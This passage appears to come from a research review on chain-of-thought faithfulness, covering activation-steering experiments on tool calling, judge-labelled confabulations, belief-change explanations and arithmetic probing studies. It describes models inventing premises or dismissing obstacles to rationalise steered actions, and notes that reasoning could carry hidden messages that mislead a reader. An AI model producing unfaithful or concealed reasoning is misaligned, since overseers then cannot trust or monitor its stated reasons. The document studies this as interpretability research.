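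Esakkiraja and colleagues propose that developers penalise a model during reinforcement learning when a probe can confidently predict its action before it reasons, so that the reasoning has more influence on the action. They have not tested this. If the probe partly detects that no tool fits the request, the penalty would also discourage the model from noticing obvious facts early.

### Pushing toward and away from a call

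The steering vector was again a difference of means, this time between the states that preceded tool calls and those that preceded other responses. The researchers took these states from the last token before the reasoning, so that nothing the model had written could influence the vector. They added the vector to induce a tool call and subtracted it to suppress one.

They applied the push both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, whereas Cox and colleagues steered only the tokens the model wrote. Applying the push during the prompt makes a changed action harder to interpret, because it could alter how the model represents the request and the tool descriptions before any early decision forms.

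For each model, benchmark and direction, the researchers tested 100 examples that they had not used to train the probes or build the vector. The suppression tests used only examples that had originally led to a tool call, and the injection tests used only examples that had not. The table shows the share of actions that changed at each steering strength, with reasoning switched on.

| Model and benchmark | Strength (α) | Call suppressed | Call induced |
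|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10% / 26% / 49% | 16% / 38% / 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6% / 12% / 26% | 11% / 32% / 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10% / 9% / 11% | 3% / 13% / 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 9% / 27% / 58% | 29% / 52% / 79% |

Stronger steering changed more actions in every setting except when GLM-Z1-9B was steered away from calls on When2Call, where the rate stayed near 10%. At the highest strength, inducing a call was easier than suppressing one in all four rows. Even at that strength, more than half of the original choices stayed the same in four of the eight settings. With 100 examples per setting, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. GLM-Z1-9B's two rows are hard to compare with each other because the researchers used larger strengths on BFCL to compensate for longer activation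 vectors.

As a control, they steered with a true-or-false direction from ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, which had similar activation norms. This changed none of the actions in any model or benchmark, whereas the random vectors that Cox and colleagues used changed many yes-or-no answers. The ProntoQA control is more demanding in one respect, because the model presumably represents that direction.

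The 0% rate is more informative for suppression than for injection. General disruption would rarely make a model produce a well-formed tool call, but garbled output could easily count as a failure to call. The control suggests that a push of that size does not garble the output. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues describe adding the control vector during generation, and if they left it out while the model read the prompt, the steering and control conditions were not fully matched.

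Steering can also change which tool a model picks. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the selected tool in 77–100% of simple prompts across 12 instruction-tuned models. The models then wrote arguments in the new tool's format, so the later text adapted to the imposed choice, as with steered reasoning.

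### With reasoning switched on and off

Users can switch off Qwen3-4B's reasoning, so Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer the same model with and without it. GLM-Z1-9B has no such option in their setup. Steering changed Qwen3-4B's actions more often with reasoning on, whereas it should have changed them less often if written reasoning let the model catch a decision that someone had imposed on it.

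| Qwen3-4B at α = 12 | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, call induced | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, call suppressed | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, call induced | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, call suppressed | 26% | 20% |

The first three gaps are well outside the margin of error, but the last is within it. At the lowest strength, the modes differed by only two percentage points in the injection tests. The gaps suggest that part of the steering's effect comes through the written reasoning, but other explanations are possible.

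The vector may work less well without reasoning. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) also steered Qwen3-4B, one of seven models, with its reasoning off. They built their vector from pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept only pairs where the first request led to a tool call and the second to a text reply.

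Their vector changed decisions far more often than 18–29% of the time. On requests with no explicit instruction to act, subtracting it from a single token at a strength of 1 stopped every call that Qwen3-4B would otherwise have made. In realistic multi-turn tasks, it changed an average of 72% of the model's decisions, counting changes in both directions. The requests were different from those in When2Call and BFCL, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, a suitable vector can easily change Qwen3-4B's decisions without reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their vector from responses with reasoning. If they used the same vector in both modes, part of the gap may arise because it was poorly suited to responses without reasoning.

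Reasoning can also make unsupported tool calls more likely without any steering. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports tests of models with no tool available and with only irrelevant ones. Models invented more calls after training that strengthened their reasoning, and also when researchers switched them from answering directly to thinking step by step. Such a tendency could make calls easier to induce with reasoning on, but it would not explain why suppressing them also worked better.

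### How the reasoning accommodates a changed action

To describe how steering changed the text, the researchers gave two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of responses to the same request, one unsteered and one steered at the highest strength. Each judge assigned the steered response to one of six classes and evaluated every pair twice, with the two responses in reverse order the second time.

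The table describes the classes and shows how often each occurred when the action changed. The counts combine both models and both benchmarks and include only cases where the two judges agreed.

| Class | What the steered response does | Changed to a call | Changed to no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | Invents facts, default values or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
| Constraint override | Notes an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
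| Inflated deliberation | Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Decision instability | Argues toward one action, then shifts to another | 4 | 32 |
| Seamless divergence | Argues fluently for the other action, with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| No meaningful difference | Differs only superficially | 0 | 0 |

When steering induced a tool call, the model nearly always invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle to it in its reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, 53 of the 58 agreed cases were invented support. The reasoning mostly showed hesitation when steering suppressed a call, but in about a quarter of these cases it was a fluent argument with no sign of conflict.

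This asymmetry partly reflects the benchmarks. A model usually makes no call because a tool is missing or the request lacks some detail. Any argument for a call has to ignore the missing tool or invent the detail, while an argument against a reasonable call only has to raise a doubt. So the difference between the two columns does not show that steering works through a different mechanism in each direction.

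Gong and colleagues offer another possible reason. They found that the instructions for formatting a tool call make models strongly inclined to make one, and that requests for analysis suppress this tendency. Qwen3-8B's average probability of opening with a tool call was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for requests to analyse or discuss code. Their vector largely captured the absence of that suppression. If Esakkiraja and colleagues' vector is similar, adding it would remove the suppression, and the model would call whatever tool was available.

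The judges agreed 62% to 93% of the time, depending on the setting. Two judges who choose among six classes at random agree one time in six. Esakkiraja and colleagues give this chance as 1 in 36, which is the chance that both judges pick one particular class. Because a few classes dominated, judges who guessed in proportion to the class frequencies would have agreed about 40–45% of the time for Qwen3-4B on When2Call. The judges' agreement there was well above that, at 74% for suppression and 93% for injection.

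Counting only the cases the judges agreed on leaves out about a quarter of the induced calls and about two-fifths of the suppressed ones. On BFCL, the judges disagreed most often over similar classes. They split between confabulated support and constraint override when steering pushed toward a call, and between inflated deliberation and decision instability when it pushed away from one. These disagreements hardly affect the contrast between invention and hesitation.

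The judges also knew which response was steered and in what direction, and this may have led them to look for faults. But among the Qwen3-4B cases on When2Call that resisted a push toward a call, they agreed on 35 and saw no meaningful difference in 33 of them.

### A song and a salon

In one injection example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The unsteered model reasons that the tool cannot play music and tells the user so. The probe had predicted a tool call with probability 0.16.

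At a strength of 12, the model again notes that the tool adjusts the volume and that the request is about playing music. It then supposes that, since the user wants the song and the tool is the volume control, "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and it makes that call. Esakkiraja and colleagues treat this as a constraint override, but the model also invented the figure of 100, which illustrates why the judges often disagreed about these two classes. In the scheme Cox and colleagues use for yes-or-no questions, this example would be closest to non-entailment.

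The example supports the answer-first view because the model describes the tool correctly throughout. If steering had made it believe that the volume control could play songs, it would probably have written that. Its reasoning still shows that the tool does not fit the request, but it uses the tool anyway.

The main suppression example is harder to classify. A user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The search tool takes a city and an optional unisex setting, and the unsteered model fills in both after five sentences of reasoning. The probe had estimated a 0.9992 probability of a tool call.

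Under steering, the model's reasoning mentions that the tool's documentation gives "New York, NY" as an example city. It then discusses whether Pleasanton also needs a state and whether to go ahead without one. The model ends by telling the user that the query is incomplete. The reasoning is 2.87 times as long as it was without steering.

The steered response is right that the documentation uses that format and that the user left out the state. A person who saw only this response might think the model overcautious but would have no reason to suspect tampering. The reasoning could be a justification for a decision already made, or steering could have made the model more doubtful about the request, and those doubts could have led to the refusal. The vector was also active when the model started its reply, so it may have caused the refusal directly, regardless of the doubts. None of the experiments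 separates this direct effect from the effect of the reasoning.

### Longer reasoning and resistance

Esakkiraja and colleagues also compared the length of the reasoning before and after steering at the highest strength. The table gives average token counts, with their ratio in brackets.

| Model, benchmark and push | Action changed | Action stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, away from a call | 537 → 741 (1.38) | 208 → 477 (2.30) |
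| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, toward a call | 420 → 735 (1.75) | 158 → 156 (0.98) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, away from a call | 442 → 791 (1.79) | 266 → 474 (1.78) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, toward a call | 431 → 598 (1.39) | 307 → 305 (1.00) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, away from a call | 1,062 → 1,606 (1.51) | 678 → 645 (0.95) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, toward a call | 542 → 568 (1.05) | 261 → 365 (1.40) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, away from a call | 623 → 1,262 (2.02) | 259 → 565 (2.18) |
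| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, toward a call | 716 → 959 (1.34) | 709 → 819 (1.16) |

The first row counts 45 changed actions, although the flip rate reported for the same setting is 49%.

When the action changed, the reasoning grew longer in all eight settings, though only slightly in one. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the extra text as the model trying to resist the steering or rationalise it. There may be a simpler explanation when the model is steered against calling a tool. A decision to call a tool normally ends the reasoning, so preventing that decision may keep the model writing.

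When steering did not change the action, pushing Qwen3-4B toward a call left the length of its reasoning almost unchanged, while pushing it away from a call roughly doubled the length. In one case where it was pushed away, a user asks for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. The steered model raises the possibility that the tool accepts only cities, considers asking whether the user means Cancun or Tulum, and then makes the same call as before, with reasoning 3.57 times as long. A steered model can therefore express doubt that has no effect on what it does.

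In all eight settings, the examples whose decisions changed under steering had longer unsteered reasoning than those whose decisions did not, although the difference was negligible in one setting. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the examples where steering induced a call and 158 tokens in those where it did not. Steering may therefore succeed mainly on requests that were already difficult for the model, in which case the flip rates are weaker evidence about choices the model makes easily.

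One example that resisted steering fits this explanation. A user asks for an application's name and version, which none of the tools can provide, and the probe puts the probability of a call below one in 100 million. Under steering, the model first says that it needs a weather tool, but the tools it then lists don't include one. It finds none of them suitable and declines, as it did without steering. The probe was much less certain about the Baby Shark request, at 0.16. In the salon example, however, steering changed the model's decision despite a probability of 0.9992. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report flip rates by the probe's confidence, which would show whether early certainty makes a decision harder to change.

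## The case that steering changes beliefs and the reasoning follows them

When a steered model writes "Lionel Messi is a basketball player," it may be making up a premise to support an answer it already has, or steering may have changed what it treats as true about Messi. In the second case, the model reasons correctly from a false belief, and its text accurately reflects that belief. Cox raised this possibility in the 2025 pilot. Models represent many concepts along overlapping directions, so steering toward "plausible" could change the facts a model recalls as well as its verdict. Cox used "belief" to mean a consistent part of the model's picture of the world, which implies that a changed belief should also show up when the model answers other questions.

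*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly models steering as a change in belief, though it says precisely why steering works is unclear.

Strong steering can produce false statements that do not support any answer. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of the summaries they wrote. Strong steering consistently introduced factual errors and repetition, although none of these properties concerns truth. A false premise in a steered chain of thought therefore does not by itself show that the model is defending an answer.

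### Early answers and honest reasoning

If steering does change beliefs, the steered reasoning could be faithful even though the answer is wrong. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that researchers studying faithfulness had mostly tested whether the final answer depends on the text alone. That property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model reached its answer.

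It is not necessary because a model may work out an easy question internally, then report the result in both its reasoning and its answer:

text ← actual reasoning → answer

Here the text is accurate even though the answer does not depend on it. Dependence on the text does not guarantee accuracy either. A model could write an argument that appears to support answer A for one reason while its wording carries a hidden message that supports A for another. The answer would then depend only on the text, but the text would still mislead a reader.

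A model that settles on its answer early can still write down its real reasons, so a probe that predicts the answer perfectly before the reasoning starts cannot show that the reasoning is unfaithful. Reasoning can also be misleading when the model settles on its answer late.

nostalgebraist also offers a thought experiment about tests that edit the text. A machine takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It releases them just before the last word of "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If they say "French", they tell the truth, but the experimenter classes them as unfaithful because the answer contradicts the explanation.

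Steering changes this story in two ways. The machine now acts on the person's thoughts instead of their voice, and in the experiments of Cox and colleagues it stays on while the person says the final word. If the machine has made them think that Parisians speak Italian, then "Italian" is an honest answer and their explanation accurately describes their thinking. If it has only made them want to say "Italian", they may have invented the claim about France to justify it, but an observer would hear the same words in either case.

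Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticise a different test, in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and label the reasoning unfaithful if the hint affects the answer but the model does not mention it. They argue that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, because a short text has to leave out much of what a model computes. On multi-step questions, many of the flagged chains of thought counted as faithful by other measures, including more than half in some models. By the same standard, a steered model's reasoning is not unfaithful just because it never mentions the steering. Its faithfulness depends on whether the premises it does state contributed to the answer.

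### Cox's reply

Cox considers the changed-beliefs explanation unlikely. He first notes that the false premises in confabulated reasoning consistently support the steered answer. Random damage to a model's knowledge would sometimes support the original answer instead, so any damage from steering would have to follow a pattern.

A push toward "implausible" could change "yes" to "no" by making the model generally sceptical. Almost any denial would support a "no", so the model might write that Messi does not exist, or that free kicks are not part of any sport, and conclude that the sentence is implausible.

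Changing the answer from "no" to "yes" is harder. For "LeBron James took a penalty kick" to be plausible, the model has to treat James as a soccer player, treat penalty kicks as part of basketball, or assign both to a third sport. If steering replaced James's sport with one of ten at random, the new sport would match the action about one time in ten.

A uniform bias could better explain the results if it made the model associate everything with one sport, such as tennis. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a modified version of its model, similarly related everything to the Golden Gate Bridge. But then the same sport would appear across answers, whereas in the pilot it changed with the question. Cox concluded that the model was more likely planning its premises to support a predetermined answer.

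This is a good argument against random damage or a fixed bias toward one subject, but it doesn't rule out a bias whose effect depends on the question.

### The words closest to the vector

The steering vector itself gives some clues about the kind of bias it might introduce. As its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a steering vector to see which tokens score highest, a method called the logit lens. Cox and colleagues did this for w and −w in all 20 combinations of model and task, discarded tokens with non-alphabetical characters, and listed the top five for each. The table shows some of the more meaningful entries.

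| Task | Toward "yes" | Toward "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms ("yes" = contains one) | impossible, Madness | no clear pattern |
| Logical deduction | no clear pattern | wrong, contradictory, conflicting |
| Social judgements | favorably, benign, harmless | unacceptable, inappropriate, prohibited |
| Sports | positive | unlikely, incompatible, distinction, whereas |

Much of the full list is noise, including fragments of computer code and of words in other languages. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, none of the five words toward "yes" is obviously related to the question, even though that probe had an AUC of 1.000. The model may still do a lot of processing after the layer the vector comes from, in which case the vector's nearest words would be a poor guide to its effect. An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence about what a vector encodes.

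Among the readable entries, "impossible" appears for anachronisms in three of the five models, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence in vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. Neither "yes" nor "no" appears in the lists. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, "impossible" is on the "yes" side for anachronisms and on the "no" side for sports, which matches what those answers mean in each task. The vector therefore seems to follow the judgement rather than the word "yes".

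This agrees with Cox and colleagues' conclusion that their probes found general concepts, not a dedicated answer feature. They still think it reasonable to call such a concept the early answer when a person could infer the answer from it. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, whose results support the answer-first view, also describes the steered signal as the model's belief that an option is correct.

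These descriptions bring the two interpretations closer together. If a model represents a sentence as implausible before it writes anything, that representation is both a belief about the sentence and an answer to the question. The interpretations still differ on whether the model recalls the premises incorrectly because its state has changed or selects them because they support its answer.

### A bias toward things that fit

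On the social questions, a push toward favourable descriptions could explain the steered text without any planning. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the words nearest the vector in the "yes" direction include "flourishing", "cheered" and "Enhancement". When weakly steered that way, the model described telling on people as "commendable", wrote that it helps protect others, and gave an approving answer. The approval follows from the favourable description.

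Cox's argument is stronger for the sports questions, but a fairly simple bias may explain those results too. The words associated with the "no" direction include "incompatible", "distinction", "dichotomy", "exclusive" and "whereas", which people use for things that don't belong together. Steering away from that concept could make the model treat whatever things it is discussing as belonging together. The sport would then vary between questions because the question supplies it.

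The pilot's confabulations fit this account well. In the examples of De'Aaron Fox's bicycle kick and Adam Thielen getting on base, and in a third about the hockey player Sean Couturier, Gemma 2 9B correctly identifies the athlete's sport, then wrongly says in the next sentence that the action belongs to that sport. For Couturier, it describes "Maradona'd" as a term for a skilful move in hockey. However, the pilot steered with the weights of a trained probe, not a difference of means, so the word lists describe a somewhat different vector.

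A small push from steering could be enough to change what the model writes. Suppose that an unsteered model, having just written that Fox plays basketball, gives "basketball" a 2% chance of completing "bicycle kicks are common in". If steering adds 4 to the natural logarithm of the odds, that chance rises to about 53%.

The Messi example is harder to explain this way because the false statement about the athlete comes first. The model must already have taken the action into account when it named his sport. It could have done this by looking back at the action in the question, but this case looks more like selecting a premise for a purpose than the other three do.

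The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives evidence that small biases can build up in this way without steering. Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter. They selected runs in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut off the reasoning from those runs at different points, copied each opening portion into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each.

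In general, the more sentences the researchers copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The hint had apparently affected the text a little at a time, by making the model more likely to recall facts that favoured the hinted answer or less likely to recheck a doubtful step. The researchers give the example of a sentence whose probability rises from 5% to 10% because of a hint. If a chain of thought had ten independent opportunities for such a sentence, the chance of at least one appearing would rise from 40% to 65%.

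This kind of nudging doesn't exactly match either interpretation. The researchers point out that a hint can favour a sentence only if the model can detect, without writing anything further, that the sentence supports the hinted answer. That resembles the answer-first view, but with many slight preferences instead of a plan. A bias toward things that fit requires even less of the model, because it would favour a false link between basketball and bicycle kicks whether or not that link helped the answer.

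Neither the changed-beliefs account nor the bias toward fit easily explains non-entailment, which made up about half of the pilot's steered outputs. When a model describes the athlete and the action correctly but still gives the steered answer, no false belief about either can explain that answer. Cox and colleagues use these cases to argue that steering does not work only by changing what the reasoning says. Someone who favours the changed-beliefs account could reply that steering changed the model's verdict but not its beliefs about the underlying facts. The text would then report the verdict honestly, but the stated facts would not be the reasons for it.

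### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would be to apply the same vector while asking the model a different question, such as which sport Fox plays or in which sport players score bicycle kicks. If steering had changed a belief in Cox's sense, the false fact should appear in these answers too. If the model answered "soccer" to the question about bicycle kicks, a lasting change of belief would be unlikely. Planning and the bias toward fit would both remain possible, since neither would cause a wrong answer to that question.

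Researchers could separate those two interpretations by asking the reverse question, whether it is *implausible* that Fox scored a bicycle kick, and applying the vector that produced "yes" in the original version. If the vector makes things seem to fit, the model should again write that bicycle kicks are part of basketball, and then answer "no". If the vector means "my answer is yes", the model should answer "yes", which it can support with true premises.

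Applying a vector from one task to another would be a similar test. A vector built from sports questions should push anachronism questions toward "no" if it encodes plausibility and toward "yes" if it encodes agreement. Cox and colleagues steered each task with a vector built from that task, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Relabelling the answers

A steering vector could also carry something shallower than a judgement, such as a preference for a particular letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by building a vector with one set of answer labels, then applying it after reassigning the labels.

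Their main test used NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. When they built the vectors, answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Each vector was the average difference between the model's states in two contexts, taken at the last token before the answer. They added it at the same token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The models answered without written reasoning. They tested four instruction-tuned models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cox and colleagues also steered.

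The vector from taboo to expected originally pointed from A to C. After the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal, the vector should raise A relative to B if it encodes the judgement, or C relative to A if it encodes the old letters. The table shows the average shift of each kind in log odds, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. A shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

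| Meaning of A / B / C during the test | Shift along the old letters | Shift along the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old letters had the larger effect in all five relabelled versions. In two of the versions other than the one in the first row, the vector moved the models away from the intended judgement on average. A researcher with only the first row would have reported that the vector controls judgements about social norms.

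The result varied by model and task. In a larger NormBank test that also changed the symbols and order of the options, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma followed the old labels, but Qwen followed the meaning. Qwen was also the exception on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social judgements, the average effect followed the meaning under all five relabellings.

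That reversal matters here because Cox and colleagues drew their social questions from the same source. However, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers on Social Chemistry than on NormBank. On NormBank, the meaning had slightly more effect than the letters halfway through the layers, and the letters had more effect only later. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the difference between the two tasks.

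A component with 15% of the vector's squared length produced 96% of the letter effect, but removing it did not make the vector follow the meaning any better. Gao and colleagues also built vectors from a point in the prompt before the options appeared. Those vectors had almost no letter effect, but they had little other effect either.

Averaging six vectors, one built under each labelling, worked better and shrank the advantage of the old labels in all four models. Llama and Gemma switched to following the meaning, Qwen followed it more strongly than before, and only Mistral kept a small preference for the old labels.

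If a study always puts "yes" on the same letter, a changed answer could mean a changed judgement or just a preference for that letter. Cox and colleagues shuffled the options in the prompts from which they computed w, so any preference for a letter should mostly cancel out, and the relabelling result does not undermine their flip rates. They also took w from a token before the reasoning, whereas Gao and colleagues took theirs from the point where the model was about to print a letter.

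Shuffling the answer letters does not control for the wording of the answers, though. In the sports questions, "yes" always came with the phrase "the sentence is plausible", and steered models often wrote their verdict in words before giving a letter. A vector that only made "plausible" more likely than "implausible" in that sentence could determine the letter without changing what the model treated as true about any athlete. Researchers could test this by building the vector with one wording of the options and steering on questions that use another.

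The tool-use experiments have no letters to shuffle, but they raise a similar problem because tool calls follow a fixed format. The vector that Esakkiraja and colleagues used may contain information about that format as well as the choice to act. They took it from a point before the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens before the call, so it is less likely to represent a direct preference for the call's opening tokens.

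Steering can also change which option a model picks without a matching change in the text it writes. Gao and colleagues tested a published refusal vector on two Llama 2 chat models. It shifted the models strongly toward the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but refusals did not increase in their free replies, as scored by three judge models.

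## The case that models work the answer out as they write

The answer-first and changed-beliefs explanations both assume that the answer, or something that settles it, exists inside the model before it starts to write. This is plausible for a question like whether an iPhone belongs at Iwo Jima, but less so for one that takes several steps that depend on each other. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much sequential work it can do before producing the next token. If a problem needs more, the model has to spread the work over many tokens, and it can write down intermediate results to use in later steps. On such problems, the model would have no early answer to justify, and the written steps would produce the answer.

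### Sums that depend on other sums

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested whether models work the answer out as they write, using small arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Every value is a single digit, and the model needs B before it can find A. Three solved examples showed the models a fixed format for the reasoning. For this problem, a model would copy out both equations, write "B=5", return to the first equation, substitute 5 for B and finish with "A=6". The nine open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, each solved at least 93% of the problems of this form.

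The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2+3=5. The table shows the best accuracy that any probe reached for Qwen 2.5 7B before and after the model began to write.

| Problem | Value | Sums needed | Before writing | During writing |
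|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 36% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 18% | at least 97% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18% | 100% |

Before the model started writing, probes could immediately read a value that the problem stated. They could partly read the result of one sum, but not the final answer to a problem with two or three sums. An accuracy of 18% probably reflects guessing. On the two-sum problem, five of the nine models had a best early score for A of exactly 17.8%, which suggests that the probes had learned only which digit was most common. Once the model was writing, probes could read each value a few tokens before it appeared in the text. When the problem included an extra equation that the answer did not need, no probe read that equation's result reliably, so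 the model apparently never worked it out.

How much the model computed in advance depended on what it was about to write. Another test on the two-sum problem used solved examples with shorter reasoning or none.

| What the examples show | Correct answers | A readable before writing | B readable before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the steps | 100% | 18% | 51% |
| Only the results (B=5, A=6) | 99.5% | 35% | 70% |
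| Only the final answer (A=6) | 78% | 41% | 69% |

Qwen 2.5 7B could therefore usually do both sums without writing anything down. But when the examples indicated that written steps would follow, it did nearly all of the work while writing them. So a model's ability to answer a question without written reasoning doesn't show that it has settled on the answer before its reasoning starts.

### Swapping internal states between problems

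Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out which earlier states the answer depends on. This method replaces part of a model's internal state with the state recorded during a different run. For example, while the model works on A=2+B, B=1+3, whose answer is 6, the researchers copy in states from a run on A=1+B, B=2+4, whose answer is 7. If the model now writes 7, the answer depends on information in the replaced states. They patched one equation and four layers at a time, on 2,000 problems, and kept the text itself fixed.

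Replacing states in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while replacing states in the problem statement had little effect. The same held for intermediate results. When Qwen 2.5 7B was about to write "B=5", its output depended on the "B=2+3" it had just written and hardly at all on the one in the question, even though a probe could partly read B there. When it went on to write "A=1+5", the 5 depended on the written "B=5" and not on the sum before it. The model therefore seems to have reused its written result instead of adding again. Some other model families showed a weak dependence on the question.

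This is good evidence that the text is not a by-product, at least for these problems. It is weaker evidence about whether an early answer shapes the text, because the researchers fixed the text in advance and treated that question as outside their scope. The probes partly address the question, since they detected no early answer that could have shaped the text. The problems are also artificial, and the model had to follow a template at every step, which left little for an early answer to distort.

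Two other experiments found answers forming late in freer text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes one that cut off a model's reasoning after each step and asked for the answer immediately. After the first step, the model could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 8.8%), and accuracy rose gradually from there. *Why2Speak* (2026) concerns models that choose whether to act or abstain. Probes placed a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through one model's reasoning predicted its decision with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, about as poorly as a baseline that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976.

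In the puzzles that Han and colleagues used, a probe could not read the final answer better than chance 16 tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion, but one token before, it succeeded 86% of the time. The jump at the end may only reflect the words the model was about to write. But the long flat stretch before the jump still suggests that the model had not decided early, because the probe should have been able to read a decision made early. In the tool-use experiments, by contrast, Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the action before the first word.

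### Corrupting one step

*The Last Word Often Wins* also describes a flaw in experiments that insert errors into finished reasoning. A model that receives a complete chain of thought tends to copy whatever answer it states, without retracing the steps. If the researcher corrupts a step but leaves the stated answer in place, the result shows only that the model can copy that answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided most of this problem by deleting everything after the corrupted step and making the model continue from there. They used questions that Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Cox and colleagues steered, had answered correctly in at least three steps. In one example, a shopper with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8 in the original step, but buys 7 more and has 12 in the corrupted step. The model may then answer 8 without comment, point out the mistake and answer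 8, or answer 12, and the error has spread only in the last case.

They collected 21,238 such continuations on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Benchmark | Accuracy without corruption | Error ignored | Error corrected | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
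| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The error spread more often on benchmarks where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning determines the answer on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

The data don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. A model that ignores a corrupted step may already have had the answer, but it may instead have redone the sum in later steps, using the numbers in the question, and so still have worked the answer out in writing. This would explain why errors spread least in grade-school maths, where problems take several steps and one would most expect a model to need to write them out.

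The division between ignored and corrected errors is also unreliable. A language model made that judgement, and the share of the remaining cases it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions. The share of errors that spread does not have this problem, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong.

Two people checked a sample of the cases labelled as spreading. They agreed with every label on GSM8K and MMLU, but with only 21 of 35 on BIG-Bench Hard. In the other 14, a program had misread the model's correct answer. If the same proportion of all the BIG-Bench Hard cases labelled as spreading were mislabelled, the true rate of spreading there would be about 25%, slightly above MMLU's 22.3%.

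Jia and Mu consider the differences within MMLU their cleanest evidence, and they are probably right, because the format and the types of corruption were the same for all 29 subjects they compared. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

### The task or the type of corruption

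Another weakness of the comparison between benchmarks is that Jia and Mu used different kinds of errors. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator, while on the other two benchmarks they inserted false statements that, for example, asserted a wrong option or ruled out the right one. Errors may have rarely spread on GSM8K only because a changed number is easy to disregard. To check, Jia and Mu also tested false statements on GSM8K and changed numbers on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

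| Share of errors that spread | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of corruption spread more errors on the harder task, 16 times as many for changed numbers and about three times as many for false statements. The size of the change to a number made little difference; adding 1 did about as much damage as doubling it.

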